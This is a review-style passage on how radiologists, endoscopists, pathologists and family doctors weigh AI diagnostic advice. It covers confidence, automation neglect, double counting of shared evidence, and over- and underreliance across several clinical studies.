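The evidence for calibration is weaker than the evidence for ability. The association was not distinguishable from chance in the readings where radiologists had the patient's history, or when Martin compared stated probabilities with the experts' labels in ten bands. Martin's main measure also ignores resolution, so Doctor B in the table would score perfectly on it without having any idea which diagnoses were doubtful. Because the analysis combines clear and ambiguous X-rays, it cannot show whether well-calibrated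 radiologists gain more on the ambiguous ones.

It also does not show that improving a radiologist's calibration would make AI more useful to them. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes an experiment that tried this with people who were not clinicians. When participants disagreed with the AI, those who had been helped to calibrate their confidence more often followed whichever side was more confident. Unlike the comparison group's, their final accuracy was higher than the AI's 75%. However, the help also seems to have improved their answers before they saw any advice, so better use of the AI explains at most part of the result.

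### How AI changes confidence

AI advice can make clinicians more or less sure, and three studies from 2026 measured this. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read mammograms of 223 breasts, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians and trainees each received four children's records. For two of the four, a program underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis.

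In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 doctors, nurses and students in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare predicts a patient's risk from their health records, charts how the risk has changed, and adds a summary written by a language model. Each participant judged five cases with it and five without.

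| Study | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cîrlig and colleagues (mammograms) | 3.95 out of 5 | 4.16 out of 5 | 46.6% | 47.6% |
| Leroy and colleagues (autism) | 1.09 out of 2 | 1.33 out of 2 | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues (AICare) | 3.29 out of 5 | 3.71 out of 5 | 62.5% | 72.5% |

Confidence rose in all three studies, though the increase in the autism study fell just short of statistical significance. None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant. For the mammograms, accuracy means choosing exactly the same BI-RADS category as two experts. BI-RADS is a standard scale that runs here from 1 (normal) to 5 (very likely cancer).

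The residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings but their classification in only 9.7%. When their confidence changed, it usually went up. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence. For 271 of these, they chose as their reason that they trusted the AI over their initial judgement, and for only 18 they said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Most of the added confidence therefore seems to have come from reassurance, and little from new evidence in the image.

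It is not clear how much of this the AI caused, because the study had no comparison in which residents read the mammograms a second time without AI, and residents could see their earlier answers when they reread them. A second look alone may make people surer. The AI may also have helped residents recognize suspicious cases. Among breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough to consider a biopsy, the share that residents also classified this way rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no increase in false alarms. But 80 of the 216 changes in classification moved away from the experts' answer.

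In the autism study, participants were about as confident when the program's suggestion was wrong (1.40 out of 2) as when it was right (1.31). The increase in confidence came almost entirely from people who had not finished their medical training, whose average went from 0.70 to 1.15. All four decisions they made when the program was wrong were also wrong, though four is far too few to estimate how often this would happen. Leroy and colleagues deliberately chose cases that the program got wrong, so the lower accuracy with AI does not predict what would happen in a clinic.

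AICare may have improved accuracy, but the study was too small to tell. Zhu and colleagues could score only eight participants, all from one hospital. The five senior clinicians did better with AICare and the three junior ones did worse, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. In interviews, participants linked their confidence to being able to check the AI's evidence against the patient's records. If such checks catch errors, some of the extra confidence is justified. But checking could also make a clinician surer of a wrong answer if the displayed evidence happens to support it.

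Extra confidence can affect a patient's care even when the diagnosis stays the same. In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, more confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. A confident resident who has correctly called a mammogram suspicious might order the biopsy without delay, but one who has missed a tumour might stop looking.

### Systems that wait for the clinician to ask

Many AI tools give advice only on request. A doctor has to notice a question before typing it into a chatbot. A hospital could also set up a classifier to show its prediction only when the clinician reports being unsure. This saves time and spares confident clinicians advice that could make them less accurate, as it did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. But such a system cannot correct an error that the clinician is confident about.

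In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents wanted to consult an extra resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI that appeared only when they wanted help would not have appeared in about a third of the cases they got wrong. The physicians in Meyer's experiment asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, but according to *Bold and Wrong* they mostly did not seek more tests or consultations.

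A hospital could instead offer advice whenever a clinician's confidence falls below a set level, but that level would be hard to choose. In the headache study by Lakhlifi and colleagues, physicians were on average more than 80% confident even in their wrong answers. A system that offered help only below 80% would probably miss many of these errors. Raising the level to 95% would catch more, but the system would then give advice on most cases.

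AI can also make such a rule less sensitive by raising clinicians' confidence. Suppose a hospital sent a mammogram to a second radiologist whenever a resident's confidence was below 4 out of 5. In the study by Cîrlig and colleagues, 30% of readings would have gone to a second radiologist before the residents saw the AI's output and only 19% afterwards, although the residents' exact agreement with the experts had hardly changed.

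If the advice were shown on every case, confident clinicians would at least see it, but they might not act on it. With the AI's output always available, the residents changed their classification in 27.0% of readings where their initial confidence was 2 out of 5, but in only 3.6% of those where it was 5. Many of the confident readings were probably right, so this does not show that the residents ignored good advice.

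The AI could also check every case in the background and alert the clinician only when its answer differs from theirs, so that clinicians do not have to recognise their own uncertainty. However, the AI's confidence has to be well calibrated, or many alerts will interrupt clinicians who were right.

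## How clinicians combine an AI prediction with their own judgement

Clinicians who receive AI advice, whether or not they asked for it, have to decide how much to change their own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much radiologists changed theirs when reading chest X-rays with an AI, and a later Danish experiment measured this in family doctors who suspected a urinary infection.

### How the radiology experiment worked

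Most of the 227 radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and the 324 patients came from Stanford. The radiologists estimated the probability of each possible finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an X-ray either alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which the AI did not have. This information can matter a great deal. For example, a white patch on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, and more likely to be cancer if not.

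To compare readings with and without AI, Agarwal and colleagues used three designs, each with a different weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and none of them twice | Never shows how one radiologist changes their mind about one patient |
| 2 | 33 | Read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings | Radiologists might remember a patient |
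| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without AI and then again with it | A second look may change the answer even without AI |

The designs gave similar results. In design 2, radiologists moved their assessments towards an AI prediction on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session, so memory probably did not distort the results much.

As in Martin's analysis, a finding counted as present if the average estimate of five expert radiologists was above 50%. The radiologists saw both the X-ray and the patient's history. The main analysis covers two broad findings: white patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. These were present about 15% of the time.

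### A more accurate AI that did not help on average

Agarwal and colleagues compared the AI with the radiologists using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that the AI or radiologist gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with a finding than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's probability and the radiologist's own would have scored 0.88, so using both could have improved on the AI alone.

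Without AI, the radiologists' estimates differed from the AI's by 21 percentage points on average, and seeing the AI's output reduced this gap by about 18%. But their estimates did not get closer to the expert panel's answers. Their average distance from those answers was 22.6 points without AI, and the AI changed it by 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The clinical history reduced the distance by 0.9 points, a small but statistically significant improvement. AI assistance also made the readings about 4% slower.

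Martin's analysis of the same data found a slight rise in accuracy. But it counted yes-or-no answers on many rare findings, so a radiologist could score well by answering "no" most of the time. The average benefit was small or absent by either measure.

The AI was CheXpert, a research model from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues first released their results in 2023. Image models have improved since, so the comparison between the AI and the radiologists is out of date. The evidence about how radiologists use an AI's probability may stay relevant for longer, although radiologists might give more weight to a system with a better reputation.

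### When assistance helped and when it harmed

Gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, its prediction moved radiologists closer to the panel's answer. Predictions in the middle of the range made both their estimates and their treatment decisions worse. Predictions above 80% were too rare to support a conclusion about their effect.

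The effect of AI assistance also depended on the radiologists' own confidence. It helped those who were unsure and harmed those who had been sure that the finding was absent. This result needs some caution because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. A radiologist who first estimates a 2% chance that the finding is present can hardly go lower on a second reading, so some of these estimates would probably have risen without AI. Sorting cases by the AI's output avoids this problem because the output for a given X-ray does not change.

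The radiologist's uncertainty about the faint patch makes the AI's advice more likely to help, but an AI output of 55% makes it more likely to harm. Agarwal and colleagues examined radiologists' uncertainty and the AI's separately, so their results do not show what happens when both are uncertain about the same patient.

One possible explanation is that the expert panel's answers were unreliable on the cases where the AI was unsure. To check, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis on the roughly 70% of cases with a definitive standard, meaning the panel's average estimate was clearly different from 50%. The pattern remained, and assistance still did not improve the average. The AI's advantage was smaller on these cases, where it outperformed 61% of the radiologists.

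The choice of standard mattered more when Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the other participants' average. The AI then beat fewer than half of the radiologists, and assistance made radiologists slightly worse on average. When estimates were instead compared with the panel's average probability, without converting it to yes or no, assistance helped slightly. These effects were all small, but they show that the finding of "no average improvement" is specific to agreement with one particular panel.

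### Measuring the weight radiologists gave the AI

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist's estimate changes after seeing the AI's output. The model uses odds. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, because the disease is three times as likely to be present as absent. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero at a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The model is

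new log-odds = b × (AI evidence) + d × (own log-odds)

The new log-odds are the radiologist's estimate with the AI's help, and the own log-odds are the estimate without it. The AI evidence is how much the AI's output should raise or lower the estimate. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the radiologist's, the AI evidence equals the log-odds of disease given the AI's output minus the log-odds of the base rate, the share of all patients who have the disease. An output equal to the base rate adds nothing, because it is only the average patient's risk.

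The weight that the radiologist gives to the AI is b, and the weight they give to their own opinion is d. A perfect user who measures the AI evidence correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. If b is larger than d, the radiologist gives the AI too much weight relative to their own information, which is called automation bias. If b is smaller, they give it too little, which is called automation neglect.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists kept most of their own opinion (d = 0.88) and used the AI's evidence at about a quarter of its strength (b = 0.26). People outside medicine also gave weight to their own initial assessments in the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), even though the AI was often more accurate. The AI in that experiment gave qualitative recommendations instead of probabilities.

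These estimates come from the best-fitting version of the model, in which radiologists treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own. But the two were not independent. Even among patients with the same panel answer, the radiologists' unaided estimates were higher when the AI's output was higher, as one would expect when both are judging the same image. Ignoring this relationship is called signal dependence neglect, and the radiologists made this error in addition to automation neglect.

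### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up when the probability of disease is above 33%, and currently estimates it at 20%. The AI's prediction adds evidence that should raise the estimate to 60%. A radiologist who gives this evidence too little weight might raise the estimate only to 30% and not recommend follow-up, so the advice doesn't change the decision. One who raises it to 40% still gives the evidence too little weight, but recommends follow-up, as they would have at 60%.

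Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds generally. A person who underweights correctly measured evidence adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but too little. If this smaller adjustment is enough to cross the treatment threshold, the full adjustment would cross it too. So whenever the advice changes the decision, the new decision is the one a perfect user would make. Individual patients can still have worse outcomes, but the expected outcome is never worse than without the AI.

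Automation bias, or giving too much weight to the AI's prediction, can lead a radiologist to a worse decision than they would have made without the AI. If the AI's evidence justifies raising the estimated probability of disease from 20% to only 30%, a radiologist who overweights it might raise the estimate to 40% and recommend follow-up that a radiologist who weighed it correctly would not.

The proof requires that radiologists give their own opinion full weight, with d exactly 1. The estimate of 0.88 is close, but allows small errors. A radiologist whose own estimate is 32% would move to 34% after seeing an AI output that adds nothing, because a d below 1 pulls every estimate towards 50%. With a threshold of 33%, that shift would change the decision, though it could not do so for a radiologist far from the threshold.

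### Why overlapping evidence can mislead

Signal dependence neglect is more dangerous because it can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. The two cases below use the estimated weights and an illustrative base rate of 0.15. They assume that the AI's outputs are calibrated and that the radiologist treats them as independent evidence.

| | Unsure radiologist | Confident radiologist |
|---|---|---|
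| Own probability of disease | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Own log-odds | 0 | −2.20 |
| AI output | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| AI evidence (compared with the base rate) | −2.16 | +1.33 |
| New log-odds | 0.26 × (−2.16) + 0.88 × 0 = −0.56 | 0.26 × 1.33 + 0.88 × (−2.20) = −1.59 |
| New probability | 0.36 | 0.17 |

An unsure radiologist who lowers their estimated probability of disease from 0.50 to 0.36 after seeing the AI's prediction moves in the right direction but not far enough. If the AI's evidence were entirely new, the correct probability would be about 0.10. Stopping at 0.36 leaves most of the advice unused, although it is still more accurate than 0.50 if the patient is healthy.

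The confident radiologist raises their estimate from 0.10 to 0.17 because the AI's output of 0.40 is well above the base rate of 0.15. An output that sounds uncertain can therefore count as evidence of disease. If the AI detected something the radiologist had not considered, raising the estimate would be right, and a perfect user would raise it to about 0.30. But if the output was 0.40 because of a faint shadow that the radiologist had already examined and recognised as an old scar, it adds no information. The estimate should then stay at 0.10, because raising it counts the same shadow twice.

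If the treatment threshold were 0.15, that small rise would turn a correct decision to do nothing into unnecessary follow-up. About a third of the rise comes from d being below 1, which alone would raise the radiologist's estimate from 0.10 to nearly 0.13. The rest comes from the AI's output.

The radiologist might even be right to lower their estimate. If the AI usually gave such shadows 0.60, an output of 0.40 would be mildly reassuring to a radiologist who had already seen the shadow. A radiologist who compared the output only with the average patient's would still take it as a warning.

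The data show this kind of error. When the AI's output was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' estimates on average, whereas a perfect user's estimates would have fallen. Agarwal and colleagues also divided the radiologists' unaided assessments into three groups, based on how someone who ignores the overlap would interpret the AI's evidence.

| Reading of the AI's evidence when ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the panel's answer with AI |
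|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and no stronger than it should be | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, but too strong | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

A version of the model with automation neglect alone predicts improvement in all three groups. Only the version with signal dependence neglect predicts harm when the evidence seems to point the wrong way, but the effects it predicts are much smaller than those observed. In the first row, for example, it predicts an improvement of 1.8 points instead of 9.5. The grouping also relies on the radiologists' unaided estimates, so chance variation between readings may account for part of the difference.

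### How firm the estimates are

The finding of signal dependence neglect is firmer than the estimated size of automation neglect. The estimate of b = 0.26 takes the radiologists' stated probabilities at face value, but many of them were poorly calibrated. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided estimates for this, the weights became b = 0.60 and d = 0.64. On these estimates, radiologists gave the AI's evidence almost the same weight as their own, but gave both too little. The version of the model with signal dependence neglect still fitted best.

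The AI's outputs were also too high on average. They averaged about 31%, roughly twice the share of findings that the panel considered present. An AI can have a good AUC despite this error, because AUC depends only on how it ranks patients. A radiologist who took an output of 40% at face value would have overestimated the risk even if all of the AI's evidence had been new to them. The model cannot easily separate this error from double counting, because it calculates the AI evidence from how often the panel confirmed a finding at each output, not from the number the radiologist saw. Some of the harm from middling outputs may therefore have come from inflated numbers.

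Agarwal and colleagues could rule out some simpler explanations. The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, so they were not accepting only its warnings for fear of being sued over a missed disease. Carelessness is also unlikely, since a cash bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference. The radiologists did not seem to distrust the tool either, as only 16% of those who completed a final survey considered it inaccurate.

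AI assistance improved the average estimates of 48% of the radiologists, so a hospital that saw no overall change might still have many radiologists whose estimates improved and many whose estimates got worse. Martin's analysis suggests that calibration may partly explain why the effect varied between radiologists.

### When one error protects against the other

Clinicians who underuse an AI give its evidence little weight, which limits the damage if they count that evidence twice. Telling them to trust the AI more could weaken this protection. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) works out when the protection matters. Its model extends the framework of Amin and colleagues to yes-or-no decisions and adds a measure of trust, the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence.

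The table applies their formula to a clinician who is right 76.0% of the time without help and an AI that is right 69% of the time alone. The two diagnoses are equally likely beforehand, and the clinician ignores any overlap.

| Share of the AI's evidence that the clinician already has | Accuracy with full weight on the AI | Accuracy with a quarter of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 78.3% |
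| 80% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| All | 74.9% | 75.9% |

When all of the AI's evidence is new to them, clinicians with low trust in the AI do more than 2 percentage points worse. When they already have most of that evidence, low trust is better, turning a small loss into a small gain. Training that persuaded radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them to allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own, could therefore make their decisions worse.

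Kong and colleagues show that a more accurate AI can make people less accurate if they ignore a large overlap between its evidence and their own, because they count more of the shared evidence twice. With full trust in the AI, this can happen once the overlap exceeds 50%, but with about a quarter of the correct trust, it can happen only above roughly 86%.

Kong and colleagues estimated trust in practice using data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that a perfect user would. In a simulation, correcting their trust added another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The participants were not making clinical decisions, and the overlap was too small to show clearly whether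 they noticed it. The size of the average gain suggests that an AI can still be very useful to people who underweight it when it has a lot of information that they lack.

### Danish doctors and an equally accurate test

In the radiology experiment, nobody could tell the radiologists exactly how much new evidence the AI had. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, avoided this problem by inventing an AI tool and stating its accuracy. They gave 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics written vignettes of women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection.

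Suspected urinary tract infections are often ambiguous. A laboratory culture can show whether bacteria are present, but it takes two to four days, and the doctor usually has to decide about antibiotics before then. Many doctors use a dipstick, a paper strip that changes colour if the urine contains white blood cells. It gives an immediate but unreliable answer.

Each physician judged six vignettes. They estimated the probability of infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics, then received a positive or negative test result and answered both questions again. For 193 physicians, chosen at random, the result came from a dipstick. For the other 179, it came from the hypothetical AI tool, which predicted the culture result from the patient's medical records and a dipstick. Huang and colleagues told both groups that their test detected 80% of infections and gave a negative result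 for 60% of patients without one.

Because the dipstick and the AI had the same stated accuracy, their results should have had about the same effect on physicians' estimates. The dipstick moved the estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI moved them by 7.6 points (41%) less. The AI's records might have included facts that were already in the vignette, such as diabetes, which would justify a slightly smaller change, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

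Much of the difference came from physicians who largely ignored the AI. Of those who saw the AI prediction, 34.1% changed their estimates by less than 3 percentage points in most vignettes, compared with 6.7% of those who saw a dipstick result. An average can therefore make everyone look mildly sceptical when many people use the advice and others reject it almost completely.

The physicians who ignored the AI tended to work in clinics that used less technology, with more consultations by telephone and fewer by email. They did not differ detectably from the other physicians in age, sex, familiarity with generative AI or the quality of their antibiotic prescribing. In written comments, they were more likely to express general scepticism or to complain that they could not see how the tool reached its answer. None of the physicians in the AI group mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Danish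 doctors rarely face malpractice suits, so doctors in other countries might raise it.

### Missing the value of a negative result

At the AI's stated accuracy, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one, because a negative result divides the odds of infection by three while a positive result only doubles them. Danish doctors know the same is true of the dipstick, which they learn to use mainly to rule infections out, but they did not apply this reasoning to the AI.

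The table shows what the estimated weights from the experiment imply for a physician who starts at 50%.

| Result | Correct new probability | Typical estimate after a dipstick | Typical estimate after the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

On average, the AI's positive result influenced physicians by nearly the right amount, but its negative result influenced them far too little. This was partly because some physicians ignored the tool, but even those who used it underweighted a negative result, while responding to a positive one at least as strongly as they should have. Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians have a practised rule for interpreting a dipstick but none for an unfamiliar AI, so they treat its positive and negative results as equally strong evidence. Giving them the accuracy figures was not enough to correct this.

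The error affected treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics changed their minds after 40% of negative dipstick results, but they were 15 percentage points less likely to do so after a negative AI result. Overall, prescribing after a negative result was 31% higher with the AI than with the dipstick, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Prescribing after a positive result did not clearly differ between the two.

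The patients were fictional, so nobody can say which prescriptions were mistakes. But if the stated accuracy was correct, physicians gave too little weight to evidence against an infection. Antibiotics don't help with many of the other conditions that cause the same symptoms, and unnecessary courses contribute to resistance.

### Counting the dipstick twice

Huang and colleagues then directly tested signal dependence neglect, which they call correlation neglect. The physicians judged three more vignettes, this time with both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. Some learned that the AI had already used the dipstick result in its prediction. The rest learned that it had not, so the two results were separate pieces of evidence.

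Two separate results should change a physician's estimate more than two overlapping ones. When the AI had already used the dipstick result, a perfect user would have changed their estimate by 7.3 percentage points less, on average. The physicians changed theirs by only 0.2 points less, which is indistinguishable from no difference, even though a reminder of the overlap appeared on every decision screen.

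The result hardly changed when Huang and colleagues excluded the physicians who had ignored the AI earlier, so simply ignoring it doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Nor does it seem to be explained by physicians thinking they could interpret the dipstick better than the AI could. Fewer than 30% said they thought this, and excluding them made no difference either.

Double counting also led physicians to prescribe more antibiotics. One group first saw the AI's prediction alone, and later saw it with the dipstick result the AI had already used. For patients with the same mild symptoms, they prescribed antibiotics about 8% of the time after seeing only a positive AI prediction. Adding the redundant positive dipstick result raised this by 8.4 percentage points, roughly doubling it. This comparison rests on only 130 decisions. It also cannot show whether a redundant negative result would have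 reduced prescribing, because all the patients had a low risk of infection.

The physicians used an imaginary tool for only a few minutes, and experience might change how they use a real one. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of lung scans by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, in which radiologists who received feedback rejected the AI less often over time but did not stop rejecting it. Rejecting the AI less often would correct automation neglect, but clinicians would not learn from this to discount evidence they had already used.

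More than three quarters of the Danish physicians said it was important to see the dipstick result separately, even when the AI had already used it. Hiding the result would prevent them from counting it twice, but it would also prevent them from noticing when the AI's prediction conflicted with it.

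## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An estimate that moves too far or too little affects the patient only if it changes what the clinician does. Many studies therefore look only at whether clinicians switch from their initial answer when the AI gives a different one. Whether switching is sensible depends on which answer is usually right when the two differ.

### When to follow the AI in a disagreement

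Suppose a clinician and an AI both judge whether each of 400 patients has a disease. On patients like these, the AI is right 65% of the time and the clinician 55%, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree on about 194 patients. The AI would be right on 117 of these (about 60%) and the clinician on 77. A clinician who has no other way to tell these cases apart should defer to the AI. If the AI's accuracy fell to 50%, it would be right in only 45% of disagreements, and the clinician should not defer.

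When a case has two possible answers and the clinician and AI disagree, whichever is more accurate on that type of case is right more often, even if it is less accurate overall. This holds even if their errors overlap, which makes disagreements rarer but more one-sided. If the same clinician and AI disagreed on only 80 of the 400 patients, the AI would be right on 60 of them, or 75%.

A clinician who followed the AI in all 194 disagreements would raise their accuracy from 55% to 65%, but would also replace 77 correct answers with wrong ones. Each of those 77 changes counts as overreliance, even though always deferring was more accurate than never deferring. To do better than the AI alone, the clinician would have to recognise some of the disagreements in which the AI is wrong.

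The rule also assumes that both errors are equally harmful. If missing the disease is much worse than treating a healthy patient, a clinician who had decided against treatment may be right to switch even when the AI is right in fewer than half of such disagreements.

### Eight patterns of reliance

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) classifies decisions into eight patterns, based on whether the clinician's first answer, the AI's advice and the clinician's final answer were each right.

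| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened | Appropriate reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The clinician followed right advice | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician rejected wrong advice | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | No |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | No |
| Right | Right | Right | Both were right from the start | Only if confidence rises |
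| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both were wrong throughout | Only if confidence falls |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The clinician found the right answer despite wrong advice | Yes |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The clinician gave up a right answer that the AI supported | No |

Their deference measure is the share of disagreements in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer. Their appropriate reliance score is the share of all decisions marked "yes" in the last column, including those marked "yes" because of a change in confidence.

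Other researchers leave out cases where the clinician and the AI agree from the start, since these cases do not show whether the clinician relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) instead uses two rates: how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, and how often they switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong. A perfect user scores 1 on both.

Cabitza and colleagues combined their experiments from six settings, with more than 300 medical professionals in total. The participants judged knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy video. They answered, saw a simulated AI's advice, and then answered again. In five of the settings, the AI was right about 80% of the time.

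The participants switched answers in 28% of disagreements with the AI, with rates ranging from 13% for the knee scans to 44% for the spinal X-rays. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer roughly twice as often as they switched. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched about a fifth as often as they kept their answer. Underreliance was therefore more common than overreliance overall. This difference was clear for the knee scans and two of the endoscopy tasks, uncertain for the heart tracings and the third endoscopy task, and reversed for the spinal X-rays.

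Some of the published figures are inconsistent, but the differences don't change the direction of the findings. The abstract gives the average gain in accuracy as 2 percentage points, while the results give 3.5 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1). The pooled estimates of over- and underreliance also differ between the text and the table. Participants who were wrong kept their answer about 1.8 times as often as they followed right advice according to the text, and 2.0 times as often according to the table.

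The average score for appropriate reliance was also 0.28, which Cabitza and colleagues classify as "poor". The AI contradicted the participants' first answer in only 27% of cases. Someone who resolved all of those disagreements correctly would still score only about 0.27, unless their confidence also moved in the right direction on other cases or they corrected an error that the AI also made. A clinician who is right, gets the same answer from the AI and remains just as confident receives no credit for that case, even if they were already at the top of the six-point confidence scale. The score therefore doesn't mean that clinicians used the advice badly 72% of the time.

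Accuracy rose even for the spinal X-rays and one of the endoscopy tasks, where the AI was less accurate than the average participant. This can happen if people follow right advice more readily than wrong advice. A second look at the case may also have helped, since participants always answered again after seeing the advice.

### Endoscopists who overruled an accurate AI

A study with a real AI shows the same patterns in more detail. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 22 endoscopists watched 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. They judged whether each video showed early cancer or a precancerous change, with and without a program that highlights suspicious areas. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnoses from tissue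 samples.

Roser and colleagues report 1,034 pairs of answers, one without the AI and one with it. In 310 pairs, the endoscopist's unaided answer differed from the AI's.

| Who was right | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept their own answer | Share that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 86 | 154 | 36% |
| The endoscopist | 20 | 50 | 29% |

The endoscopists rejected right advice nearly eight times as often as they followed wrong advice. They were right 69% of the time without the AI and 74% with it, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 36% of the time if it was right and 29% if it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Switching still improved their accuracy, mainly because the AI was right in 77% of the disagreements.

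The overall accuracy figures would not have revealed this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) explains that the same gain can come from following right advice more often or from telling right and wrong advice apart. It also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, a pattern the endoscopists fit.

Roser and colleagues suggest that endoscopists would have been right in about 16% more cases if they had always followed the AI. That figure counts the 165 decisions in which the endoscopist ended up wrong although the AI was right, but leaves out the 55 in which the endoscopist ended up right although the AI was wrong. The net gain would have been 110 decisions, or about 11%. The abstract also gives 9% as the share of initially correct diagnoses that became incorrect, but according to the tables, 9% is the share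 of all changed answers that went from right to wrong against correct AI advice. Only 31 of the 710 initially correct diagnoses, about 4%, became incorrect for any reason.

The four experts in the study followed right advice in 28% of disagreements, and the other endoscopists in 38%. Both groups followed wrong advice a little under 30% of the time. Distrust of the AI doesn't seem to explain why they rejected so much right advice, since those who completed a survey generally rated it as trustworthy. When interviewed, endoscopists often had no specific reason for overruling the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

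Endoscopists were already unsure when they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Their average confidence before these switches was 2.80 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 3.44 before they changed a wrong answer to a right one. The AI's output was also often unstable on the videos where they switched to a wrong answer. It highlighted an area continuously for more than three seconds in only 37.5% of these cases, compared with 82.2% of successful corrections. In the other wrong switches, the highlighting often flickered on and off.

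Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, found a similar overlap. Eight pathologists examined 115 tissue samples from the larynx, with and without a real AI. They recognised 82.7% of invasive cancers without the AI and 88.8% with it. But in 19 readings, both the pathologist and the AI missed a cancer. All 19 came from six samples on which the AI had reported low confidence. In five of these readings, the pathologist had recognised the cancer without the AI.

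### Mammograms with deliberately wrong advice

An experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 made overreliance seem a much greater danger. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

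Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for almost 80% of the mammograms with a right AI suggestion and less than 20% of those with a wrong one. In the most experienced group, which had only five members, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. The right and wrong suggestions accompanied different mammograms, so some of the fall may reflect harder cases. Some may also reflect right suggestions raising accuracy, rather than wrong ones lowering it.

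Taib, Partridge and colleagues made a better comparison in *Automation bias in action*, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. The AI marked every area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion of cancer. Taib and colleagues picked the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of these and marked an area in the other 14, where the women did not have cancer.

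On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. The AI's false marks did not mislead readers in the same way. On mammograms with these marks, median specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly judged not to need more tests, rose from 21% to 39%.

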